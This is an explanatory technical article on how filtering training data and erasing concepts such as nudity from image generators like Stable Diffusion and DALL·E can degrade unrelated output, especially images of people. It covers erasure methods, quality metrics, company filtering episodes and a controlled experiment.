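# Collateral quality loss when image generators are trained to avoid one harm category

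## How image generators are trained to avoid one kind of content

Text-to-image generators are trained on images from the web, usually with little curation, so they can produce nudity, gore and hateful imagery. Researchers and developers have tried many ways to stop a model from producing one such class of unwanted image, called a harm category, without affecting the rest of its output. Suppression means any change made for this purpose, whether to the training data, the model's weights or the way it produces images.

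Training an image generator to avoid one kind of content can also damage content that nobody meant to change, which is called collateral loss. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of latent diffusion models, the class that includes Stable Diffusion, after three published methods had removed nudity from them. When given the prompt "A person", the models produced images with no recognisable person. People appear in nearly every picture of nudity, and the methods removed both. The causes of collateral loss lie in how the generator works and in what exactly the suppression changes.

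### From prompt to image

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. The usual test case is Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose weights anyone can download. Its text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers. Its denoising network, a design called a U-Net, takes a noisy image and the embeddings and predicts the noise in the image. The sampling program subtracts a little of that noise and runs the network again, typically about 50 times. The denoising happens on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

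Text enters the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. In each one, one matrix of weights turns a token's embedding into a "key" and another turns it into a "value". Each location in the half-finished image has a "query", and the better that query matches a token's key, the more of the token's value is added at that location. The prompt therefore reaches the image through the key and value matrices, and several suppression methods change only these. Other layers also affect what appears in the image. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar car images and found that cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while other layers contributed either way.

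The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so other tokens' embeddings also carry some of a word's meaning. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still generated a puppy. According to *MACE*, the early denoising steps for a portrait of the actor Paul Walker produce a vague face that could belong to anyone, and only later steps determine whether it becomes Paul Walker or Paul Wesley. Changing the early steps can therefore affect portraits of anyone named Paul.

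One more piece of machinery is necessary, because the best-known suppression method is a small variation on it. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. It can do both because its training left out the text at random some of the time. Writing e for a noise prediction, the sampling program then uses

e(no prompt) + α[e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

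with α greater than 1. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and α exaggerates it. This is classifier-free guidance, or prompt guidance for short. A real prediction has thousands of values, but one is enough to see the effect. If e(no prompt) is 0.2, e(prompt) is 0.5 and α is 7.5 (a common setting), the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45.

Among newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a transformer in place of the U-Net, while Infinity generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by diffusion. These differences matter for the evidence because most evaluations of training-based removal used U-Net models, as Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. Their experiments cover the newer designs but test the removal of artistic styles and objects, not nudity.

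### Where suppression acts

The earliest way to intervene is to delete unwanted images from the training data before training the model, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did with sexually explicit pictures. That run took 150,000 GPU-hours on a dataset of five billion images, and a developer who discovers another problem afterwards has to train the model again. Filtering can also miss part of the system. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues point out in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the filtering for version 2.0 applied to the diffusion model's data but not to its text encoder, which others had already trained.

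Concept erasure starts instead from a finished model and changes its weights so that a named concept no longer appears. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, from closed-form editing, which computes the new weights in one calculation. The shortcut is possible because a key or value matrix does nothing more complicated than multiply an embedding. In Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, the old matrix W₀ gives way to the matrix W that minimises

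Σ ‖W c − W₀ n‖² + Σ ‖W p − W₀ p‖²

The first sum runs over the embeddings c to erase, each paired with a neutral substitute n. For nudity, n is the embedding of an empty prompt. The second sum runs over embeddings p that should keep their old output. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute.

Preference and reward training also change the weights, but they use judgements of whole images rather than the name of a concept. In preference training, the developer supplies a safe and an unsafe image for each prompt and raises the model's probability of producing the safe one relative to the unsafe one. In reward training, a separate model scores each generated image, and the updates push the average score up. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, lists one preference method, SafetyDPO, with Stable Diffusion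 1.5 and SDXL as its targets. The developer doesn't have to define nudity in words because the pairs or the scorer define it implicitly, but they also convey any other features that happen to distinguish good examples from bad.

Suppression can also happen while the model is producing an image. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) changes none of the model's weights. It adds a third noise prediction at each step, for a text listing twenty kinds of unwanted content from "hate" to "cruelty", and the sampling program moves the image towards the user's prompt and away from this list. To keep the changes small, it corrects only the values where the prompt's prediction minus the list's prediction falls below a threshold. It also normally starts only after a few warm-up steps, when the composition has formed. Schramowski and colleagues offer four strengths. On nude images, the medium setting produced, for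 example, a bikini, and the two stronger settings produced progressively more clothing.

Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete such a correction. They can also delete output filters like Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which inspects the finished picture and replaces it with a black one if it finds something unsafe. Kumar and colleagues call these methods external and those that alter the model itself internal. This distinction is the main reason researchers turned to erasure for models with public weights. It matters much less when a company serves images from its own machines.

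### The objective of Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which dates from 2023, is no longer the strongest method, but many of its successors borrow its objective or react against it. Its starting point is a statement about probabilities. Let x be an image and c the concept to erase. The new model should produce x with a probability proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where both probabilities come from the base model, the generator before any safety change. An image that plainly shows c has a high P(c | x), so the division makes it rarer. An image with no trace of c has a low one and becomes relatively more common. The number η sets the strength.

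A diffusion model does not work with these probabilities directly. Its noise predictions do, however, stand in for the gradient of their logarithm, and with Bayes' rule the expression above turns into a target for the new model's prediction on prompt c:

e(no prompt) − η[e(c) − e(no prompt)]

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. With the same single values as before, e(no prompt) = 0.2 and e(c) = 0.5, the concept contributes 0.3. If η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is as far below 0.2 as e(c) is above it. A target of 0.2 would amount to treating "nudity" as an empty prompt. If η = 3, the target is 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7.

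Training requires the concept's name but no pictures. Gandikota and colleagues keep one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fixed and train another. The trainable copy generates partly denoised images from the prompt "nudity". For each image, the fixed copy makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the formula combines them into the target. The loss is the squared distance between the trainable copy's prediction and that target. In the example, it starts at (0.5 − (−0.1))² = 0.36 and shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches −0.1. The published recipe runs for 1,000 updates.

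Developers also choose which weights to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the words of the prompt, which makes it suitable for erasing a named artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers of the denoising network. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends ESD-u for nudity because Stable Diffusion also produces nudity from prompts that never mention it.

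### Why other concepts move, and the retain term

The ESD loss uses only the prompt for the concept being erased, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt. A toy network with two weights shows how the change spreads. Suppose it predicts 0.2, plus a if the prompt involves a person, plus b if it involves nudity, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. It then predicts 0.5 for "nude person", as above, and 0.3 for "person".

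The model is now trained to predict −0.1 for "nude person", which is 0.6 lower than before. Because a and b affect the prediction equally, gradient steps lower each by 0.3, to −0.2 and −0.1. The prediction for "nude person" now matches the target exactly, but the prediction for "person" has also fallen, from 0.3 to 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.0, even though that prompt never appeared in this training.

The standard remedy is a retain term, a part of the training objective that keeps the changed model close to the base model on chosen harmless prompts. The plainest version comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*:

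ESD loss + γ × average of ‖e_new(r) − e_base(r)‖²

Here r ranges over a list of retain prompts, and γ sets how much weight preserving them gets relative to erasing the concept. Zhang and colleagues added this term because they were also training the model against attacks. They argue that the ESD loss only moves the model away from a concept and does nothing to preserve ordinary images during that additional training.

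In the toy network, a retain term for "person" fully preserves the output for that prompt. The only weights that satisfy both requirements are a = 0.1 and b = −0.4, which put "nude person" at −0.1 and leave "person" at 0.3. But b has now fallen by 0.6, compared with 0.3 without the retain term. The output for a third prompt that depends on b alone and isn't covered by the retain term, such as one for a classical marble statue, therefore changes twice as much as it would have without the term.

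A real denoising network has hundreds of millions of weights and far more room to separate concepts, so the toy example exaggerates the overlap between them, but the overlap is still a concern. Kim and colleagues suspect that text encoders such as CLIP, the model family that includes Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, place concepts that often occur together in overlapping regions of the embedding space. They offer this as a possible explanation for the missing people. They also criticise the usual retain lists, which come from image dataset class names, dictionaries or prompts written by a language model. These lists tend to hold generic concepts, but the concept most at risk may be one that resembles the suppressed concept or often appears with it.

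Methods that train the text encoder have their own form of retain term, which penalises any difference in direction between the old and new embeddings of each harmless prompt. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, object that this term treats each prompt separately. Small shifts may change which prompts lie closest to one another even if each embedding stays near its old position.

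### Ten methods

Most comparisons include the same few methods. Several of these methods defend against adversarial prompts, which are prompts or prompt embeddings chosen to make a model produce the suppressed content.

- ESD fine-tunes the denoising network towards the reversed guidance target, with no retain term.
- UCE rewrites the key and value matrices in one calculation, with an optional list of concepts to preserve.
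- MACE edits the same matrices so that neighbouring words stop carrying traces of the concept, then trains a small add-on module for each concept and merges up to 100 of them.
- RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applies UCE, calculates an embedding that still brings the concept back, erases that too, and repeats.
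- Receler, from Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, inserts small eraser modules after the cross-attention layers, trains them on the ESD target and on adversarial prompts, and penalises changes outside the image regions linked to the concept.
- AdvUnlearn, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts and uses the retain term given above.
- STEREO, from Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, collects strong adversarial prompts over several rounds of erasing and attacking, then goes back to the original model and erases once, with an anchor concept to hold harmless content steady.
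- DES (Distorting Embedding Space) trains the text encoder with three loss terms, which the survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) describes: one moves unsafe prompts towards safe embeddings, one holds safe prompts in place, and one neutralises the embedding of "nudity" itself.
- Safe-CLIP, from the paper *Safe-CLIP* (2023), fine-tunes CLIP on matched safe and unsafe sentences and images, so that unsafe input no longer leads to the unsafe region of the embedding space.
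- SLD steers each sampling step away from a written list of unwanted content and changes no weights.

### How researchers measure the result

An evaluation has to check whether the harm category is gone and whether the model can still generate everything else. The common test for the first is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues published with SLD. They chose 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword they took up to 250 prompts from Lexica, a public collection of pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion, and then removed duplicates. Many of the prompts look innocent because the search matched keywords to pictures rather than to the wording of prompts. An automatic text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but automatic detectors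 judged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them inappropriate, so a filter for bad words would miss most of the prompts that lead to such images.

Researchers count nudity by running NudeNet, an automatic detector of exposed body parts, on the generated images. NudeNet makes errors, and the count also depends on which body parts the researchers include and the confidence threshold they set. Gong and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 and counted 646 exposed parts in the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from I2P prompts, of which 342 were feet, bellies or armpits. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Reductions in nudity are therefore hard to compare across papers.

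The attack success rate is the share of test prompts, adversarial or plainly unsafe, that yield an image judged to contain the suppressed content. A lower rate means a stronger defense. The rate depends heavily on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues report 100% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 in their nudity test, while Yousaf and colleagues report an average of 67.6% for their unmodified base model across their tests.

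For everything else, most papers generate images from the captions of COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and report two numbers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far a set of generated images lies from a reference set. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features. With m₁ and m₂ as the average features of the two sets, and C₁ and C₂ as their covariance matrices (which record how the features vary together), the distance is

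‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and two identical sets score zero. The score belongs to the whole set, so no single image has an FID.

The choice of reference images changes what FID measures. Compared with real photographs, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 14.50 in the ESD paper and 16.7 in the AdvUnlearn paper. Gong and colleagues use the base model's own images as the reference, so their FID measures how much the edit changed the output, regardless of whether quality improved or declined.

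CLIPScore measures the overall similarity between an image and its prompt, with higher scores being better. CLIP converts both into embeddings, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by a constant. Like FID, it does not measure whether a picture has the right number of objects or the right colours. The scale also varies between papers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 31.33 in Gong and colleagues' paper and 0.1592 in the ESD paper, so a CLIPScore is only comparable with others from the same experiment.

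## Filtering the training data and the loss of people

Deleting unwanted images before training avoids the problem of shared weights, since nobody has to change a finished network, but it moves the collateral loss to the dataset. The harmless pictures that most resemble nudity are pictures of people, so a nudity filter tends to delete some of those too, which leaves the model with fewer examples of what people look like.

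### How a nudity filter removes harmless pictures

Nobody can check billions of images by hand, so developers use a classifier, a program that scores how likely each image is to be explicit. They delete every image that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more explicit images but also deletes more harmless ones.

A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still delete more harmless images than explicit ones, because explicit images are rare. Suppose a dataset has 100 million images, of which 1 million are explicit, 29 million are harmless pictures of people and 70 million have no people in them. A mild filter deletes every explicit image, along with 4% of the harmless pictures of people and 0.5% of the pictures without people. A strict filter also deletes every explicit image, but it deletes 40% and 5% of the other two groups, respectively. The table shows how many millions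 of images remain.

| | Before filtering | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, with people | 29.00 | 27.84 | 17.40 |
| No people | 70.00 | 69.65 | 66.50 |
| Total | 100.00 | 97.49 | 83.90 |
| Share with people | 30% | 28.6% | 20.7% |

A perfect filter would have left people in 29.3% of the images, so nearly all of the strict filter's effect comes from its mistakes. Of the 16.1 million images it deletes, 15.1 million are harmless.

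The average also understates the loss of particular kinds of picture. Suppose that 2 million of the harmless pictures show swimmers, sunbathers and people in bed, and that the strict filter deletes 90% of these. Only 200,000 remain, and their share of the dataset falls from 2% to 0.24%, a drop of almost nine tenths. The share of people in general falls by about a third. A model trained on the filtered data could draw a standing man in a suit well and still have trouble with a woman lying on a beach.

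The invented error rates are plausible given published ones. Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on that collection, describes an early classifier that recognised 96.45% of sexual images but wrongly discarded 7.96% of safe ones. The unsafe category included pictures labelled "sexy" as well as pornography. At these rates, filtering the invented dataset would remove about 1 million explicit images and 7.9 million harmless ones.

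LAION, the organisation behind the collection, also built a classifier that works from an image's CLIP embedding. *DataComp* (2023) gives its accuracy as 96.1%, a figure that does not separate missed explicit images from wrongly deleted harmless ones. The classifier's scores run from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, and LAION recommends a threshold of 0.5, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). Developers often set a lower threshold. For *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), researchers filtered LAION-Pop, a selection from the larger collection, at 0.2, and over 90% of the images passed.

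Developers still accept false positives. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset of captioned images drawn mainly from the web, describes a rule that deletes an image if any of several classifiers flags it. The safety steps together removed 2.1% of a pool of about 121 million images. That share is small, but it does not show which harmless images were removed.

### DALL·E 2 and the missing women

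In 2022 OpenAI described how it had filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. It set the thresholds to catch as much bad data as possible, even if that meant removing good data too. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later, but that removing something the model has already learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break any rule.

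To see how the filters affected the output, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The copy trained on filtered data produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data produced more images of men than of women, while the other produced almost exclusively images of men.

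OpenAI then counted words in the captions of the two datasets and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes, both of which could contribute. The web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so that even an accurate filter removes more images of women, and the classifiers themselves may be biased.

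These counts alone are too small to explain the change in the images for "a ceo". If the two words had been equally common at first, the filter would have moved the split from 50–50 to about 48–52. Either the filters removed far more women from business pictures than from the data as a whole, or the model amplified a modest imbalance. OpenAI gives no counts of men and women for the prompt, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The cause is much more certain, because the two GLIDE models differed only in their data.

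OpenAI's remedy was to weight the remaining images differently in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that was half cats and half dogs, leaving two thirds cats and one third dogs. Doubling the training loss on every dog picture restores the balance, as if each one appeared twice.

Real datasets don't come with such neat groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image is then

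P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the full dataset, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This ratio estimates how common that sort of image is in the full dataset relative to the filtered one. Dogs make up 1/2 of the full dataset and 1/3 of the filtered one, so an accurate classifier gives a dog picture a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A cat picture gets a weight of 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

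After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased prompts. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. Reweighting brought most of the words tested closer to their original frequencies, though OpenAI calls word frequency only a proxy for bias.

Reweighting can restore the proportion of people in the training data, but it cannot bring back the removed images. In the invented dataset, a weight of about 1.45 on the images of people that pass the strict filter, with a matching reduction for everything else, would return their share to 30%. The model would still learn from 17.4 million different pictures of people instead of 30 million, and no weight can restore a pose that the filter removed entirely. OpenAI also kept its weighting classifier weak on purpose,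 because a powerful one might have learned the filter's own rule. A weak classifier can recognise a broad group such as women, but it would probably under-correct for a narrow group such as sunbathers.

For its next model, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI reports that this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures for either. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in the images tended to be white, young and female. This reverses the "a ceo" result, but so much else had changed between the models that the reversal can't be attributed to the filters alone.

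Looser filtering made OpenAI rely more on other safeguards. The early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual images, occasionally even from innocent prompts such as one about a picnic in a park. OpenAI added prompt checks, blocklists and a classifier for finished images. When the classifier detected a sexual image, the system ran the prompt again and steered the sampling away from whatever had triggered the detection. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke unintended sexual images, the rate of such images fell to 0.7%. OpenAI could use these checks instead of strict filtering because it runs the model on its own servers, where users cannot remove them.

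### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI could not rely on such checks with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released with public weights in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that Stability AI could not let people generate both children and pornography with the same model, because that would be a recipe for disaster. The company chose to filter adult content out of the training data.

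Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reported that the previous version's dataset had greatly improved images of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. But the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company made the filter less aggressive to reduce false positives and trained the model further on the resulting data. It reported better anatomy and hands.

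Stability AI gave both filter thresholds in its model cards, the technical descriptions that accompany the weights. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company filtered the data for 2.0 with LAION's classifier at a threshold of 0.1, which the card describes as conservative. For 2.1 it raised the threshold to 0.98. LAION recommends 0.5, so Stability AI went from a much stricter filter than LAION advised to a much looser one.

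The new threshold applied only to the last part of training. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the smaller 2.1 model started from the finished 2.0 model, which had already trained for 1.4 million steps on strictly filtered data, and trained for another 220,000 steps at 0.98, about 14% of the total. For the higher-resolution model, Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page for the weights, lists 55,000 more steps at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98. The steps at 0.98 were about 8% of all its training. If the looser filter was responsible for the improvement, a fairly short period of additional training recovered much of what was lost under the strict one.

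The same catalogue page still gives a threshold of 0.1 in its general paragraph on training data, apparently left over from 2.0. The cards for both versions also include a warning that the model may not generate faces and people properly, so the warning is not evidence of a difference between the versions.

It is harder to determine how much of the trouble came from the filter. Stability AI did not publish the number of images of people the filter removed or any measurement of anatomy in either version. It also lists more data and more training among the differences between 2.0 and 2.1, and either could have improved hands. Comparisons with version 1 are even less reliable, because version 2 also has a new text encoder. Fortune reported that Mostaque attributed 2.0's trouble with celebrities and artists' styles, two other common complaints, to the new encoder.

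Still, the episode helps answer a question that the invented dataset raises, which is whether a model draws bodies badly because it has seen no nudes to learn anatomy from or because the filter deleted too many clothed people. Stability AI says the looser filter still removed adult content, yet anatomy improved. That favours the second explanation, although a threshold of 0.98 probably also let some nudity back in.

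The strict filter did make the model less useful for pornography. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that people who wanted to make sexual images found version 2.0 unhelpful. On CivitAI, a site where users share models and images, filtering was associated with less sexual use across the versions of Stable Diffusion, though the paper acknowledges that changes in architecture or users' preferences may have contributed.

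### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Many users blamed filtering again in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The company's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* presented realistic hands and faces as a strength of the model, but users soon posted images of bodies with mangled hands and misplaced limbs. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* collected examples from ordinary prompts such as "photograph of a person napping in a living room" and "woman laying on a beach". One user reported getting one decent image in 20 attempts with the same prompt.

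In *Girl lying on the grass*, a discussion started by DIOcheng, users found that people standing and facing the camera usually looked fine, while side views and other poses went wrong. DIOcheng had tried many ways to generate a girl lying on grass, without success, although SDXL, Stability AI's model from the previous year, handled the subject well. Several users praised the new model's landscapes and text rendering, but others found that its living rooms were also full of errors.

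A strict nudity filter might produce roughly this result, and Stability AI had filtered its data. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* quotes the company's research paper, which describes using detection models to remove explicit content before training. Justin Maier, the head of Civitai, blamed the poor anatomy on Stability AI's concern with safety. But 404 Media could not confirm the users' explanation, and Stability AI did not respond to a request for comment.

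Maier had made the same charge against SDXL in December 2023, arguing that removing adult content had made it worse at drawing even fingers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* infers instead that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual content with SDXL. SDXL's technical report gives no details that would settle the matter. Users who complained about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium cited SDXL as the model that got bodies right. These conflicting accounts suggest that opinions about what a company removed from its data are a poor guide to why a model fails.

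Filtering was one of several proposed explanations. Some users thought the model needed long, detailed prompts. Model size was another possible cause, since the released version had 2 billion parameters and Stability AI offered larger versions through its paid service. In a thread by j4k3, one user ran the same prompt on the paid service and on the released weights, and got a far better image of a person from the service. If both models had learned from the same filtered data, this would count against filtering as the whole explanation, but it was a single comparison and the models may have differed in more than size.

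Other users suspected that Stability AI had damaged the finished model on purpose. One reported that images became badly distorted whenever a prompt came close to unsafe content. Suppression applied after training can remove or distort people, so this was possible, but nobody produced evidence of it.

In its *License Update*, Stability AI later attributed the problems mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". The company did not mention the nudity filter. Such a filter could make certain poses rare, but so could the choice of sources or the fact that people post more pictures of themselves standing than lying down.

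The successor didn't settle the question either. Stability AI conceded in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* (October 2024) that the earlier release had not fully met its standards. It had changed both the architecture and the training procedure of the medium-sized model, so an improvement in anatomy could have come from either. A fair test would have changed only the filter, and Stability AI published no such comparison for any of its models.

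### A controlled experiment on filtering

In *No Safe Dose* (May 2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues repeatedly trained a 1.2-billion-parameter version of the text-to-image model PRX on datasets that differed only in their size and their share of unsafe images. The main dataset contained 7.94 million images, most of them made by other image generators. The classifier LlavaGuard marked 1.2% of the images as unsafe, in nine categories that included nudity, violence and weapons.

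The researchers removed these images to create a 0% dataset and added extra copies of unsafe images to create 5% and 9.6% datasets. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts that were unsafe or designed to provoke unsafe output. LlavaGuard also classified the generated images, and three other classifiers ranked the full-size datasets in the same order. The researchers measured quality with FID, CLIPScore and ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, with higher scores being better.

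| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 |

Unsafe output on the unsafe prompts rose with the share of unsafe training data and then levelled off. On the 1,000 safe prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, whatever its training data.

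Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. The fully filtered model has the worst FID and ImageReward scores in the table, but by tiny margins, and neither score changes steadily with the amount of unsafe data. Friedrich and colleagues therefore call the filtered model indistinguishable from the others.

Even when the training data contained no images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe, 16.6% of the model's output was unsafe. To test whether missed images were the cause, the researchers kept only images that all four classifiers classified as safe, which lowered the rate only to 13.6%. A model trained on real photographs that LlavaGuard had classified as safe produced 23.1% unsafe output, so the artificial images were not the cause either. The researchers conclude that the model can combine elements learned from safe images into unsafe ones.

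Those last few points required removing far more images, which is the most interesting result for collateral loss. Removing the original 1.2%, or about 96,000 images, lowered unsafe output by 4 points. The stricter rule removed another 1.15 million images, 12 times as many, and lowered it by only 3 more. At least two of the other three classifiers agreed that an image was unsafe for just 1% of the images LlavaGuard had passed, so only one classifier had flagged most of the images in this second cut.

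Further training undid part of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers considered safe. Unsafe output from the fully filtered model rose by 8.7 percentage points, to 25.3%. The other models trained on the 8-million-image datasets started higher and rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points, so the filtered model was still the safest, but by a smaller margin. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its images more realistic, which also made unsafe images easier to produce. Developers routinely fine-tune their models before release, so the rate measured before fine-tuning may understate how much unsafe output a released model produces.

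### Why a small filter can be harmless and a large one harmful

These results don't contradict the experience with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, because the filter that Friedrich and colleagues tested for quality deleted only 1.2% of the dataset. If people appeared in 30% of the images and every deleted image showed a person, the share with people would fall only to 29.1%. Only about two fifths of the unsafe images were nude or sexual, and weapons were the largest category. OpenAI's filters removed about four times as large a share of the data, and Stability AI's removed so many images of people that the company called the loss dramatic.

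The stricter rule, which discarded nearly 15% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, would have been a much better test of collateral loss. The quality comparison covers the main datasets but not the model trained under that rule. The researchers also did not train a model on unfiltered photographs to compare with the one trained on filtered ones. The finding of no measurable quality loss therefore applies to a light filter on mostly artificial images.

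Experiments on artificial images may also miss damage from filtering that would show up with real ones. The artificial images came from other generators, whose makers may have filtered their own data or trained the generators to avoid nudity. If certain poses were already rare in the images, a new filter could remove only a few of them. This is a conjecture, but the classifiers did behave differently on the two kinds of data. LlamaGuard-3, for example, flagged 12.8% of the mostly artificial dataset and only 3.4% of the real photographs.

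The quality measures were coarse as well. FID and CLIPScore can both miss a malformed arm. ImageReward may penalise one, but it was not built to check anatomy. None of the three would show that a model had become worse at drawing people lying down if the test captions seldom mention them. The models were also fairly weak to begin with. Their FID of about 28 is much worse than the 14.5 to 16.7 that other papers report for Stable Diffusion 1.4, though scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. A little extra damage to bodies is easier to overlook in a model that already draws them imperfectly.

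Tests for particular content can detect losses that general scores would miss. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) compared filtered and unfiltered models that started with the same weights and received their training images in the same order. One check was whether the filtered models still produced playgrounds, a harmless scene related to the content the filters targeted. On one dataset, the standard filter caused no significant drop in playgrounds, but models trained with a different filter setting produced fewer than the unfiltered model. A similar check for nudity filters would count people and poses in images from harmless prompts.

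## Missing and distorted people after nudity is suppressed

People vanish from a model's images after concept erasure because a picture of nudity is also a picture of a person, and the erasure step has no rule for separating the two. A shortage of training pictures can't explain the loss, since concept erasure starts from a model that can already draw people.

### Why erasing "nudity" endangers "person"

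Given the prompt "nudity", Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws a naked person, adding a face, arms and a human outline that the prompt doesn't mention. The difference that ESD subtracts, e("nudity") − e(no prompt), contains everything the model adds, including the person.

In the toy network, the prediction is 0.2 without a prompt, a person adds 0.1 and nudity adds 0.2. With η = 1, the ESD target for a nude person is 0.2 − (0.1 + 0.2) = −0.1. A target that removed only the nudity would be 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1. The ESD formula cannot produce 0.1 because it uses only the sum of the two contributions, 0.3, so a third of its push is away from people rather than nudity.

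On its own, this would only stop the prompt "nudity" from producing people. The damage spreads to the prompt "person" because the model uses the same weights for both prompts and, Kim and colleagues suspect, because the prompts' embeddings overlap.

Nudity may also be harder to isolate than other erasure targets. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) argues that it is more abstract than an object or a painting style because it arises from posture and exposed skin together. The paper tests an existing method that edits a single matrix in the first block of the text encoder. On 931 I2P prompts, the edit cut the share of unsafe images from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIPScore on ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. A more aggressive version lowered the unsafe share to 0.75% and the CLIPScore to 0.187.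 The paper's explanation is that the early layers hold basic features that many prompts share, so there is no separate nudity feature there to remove.

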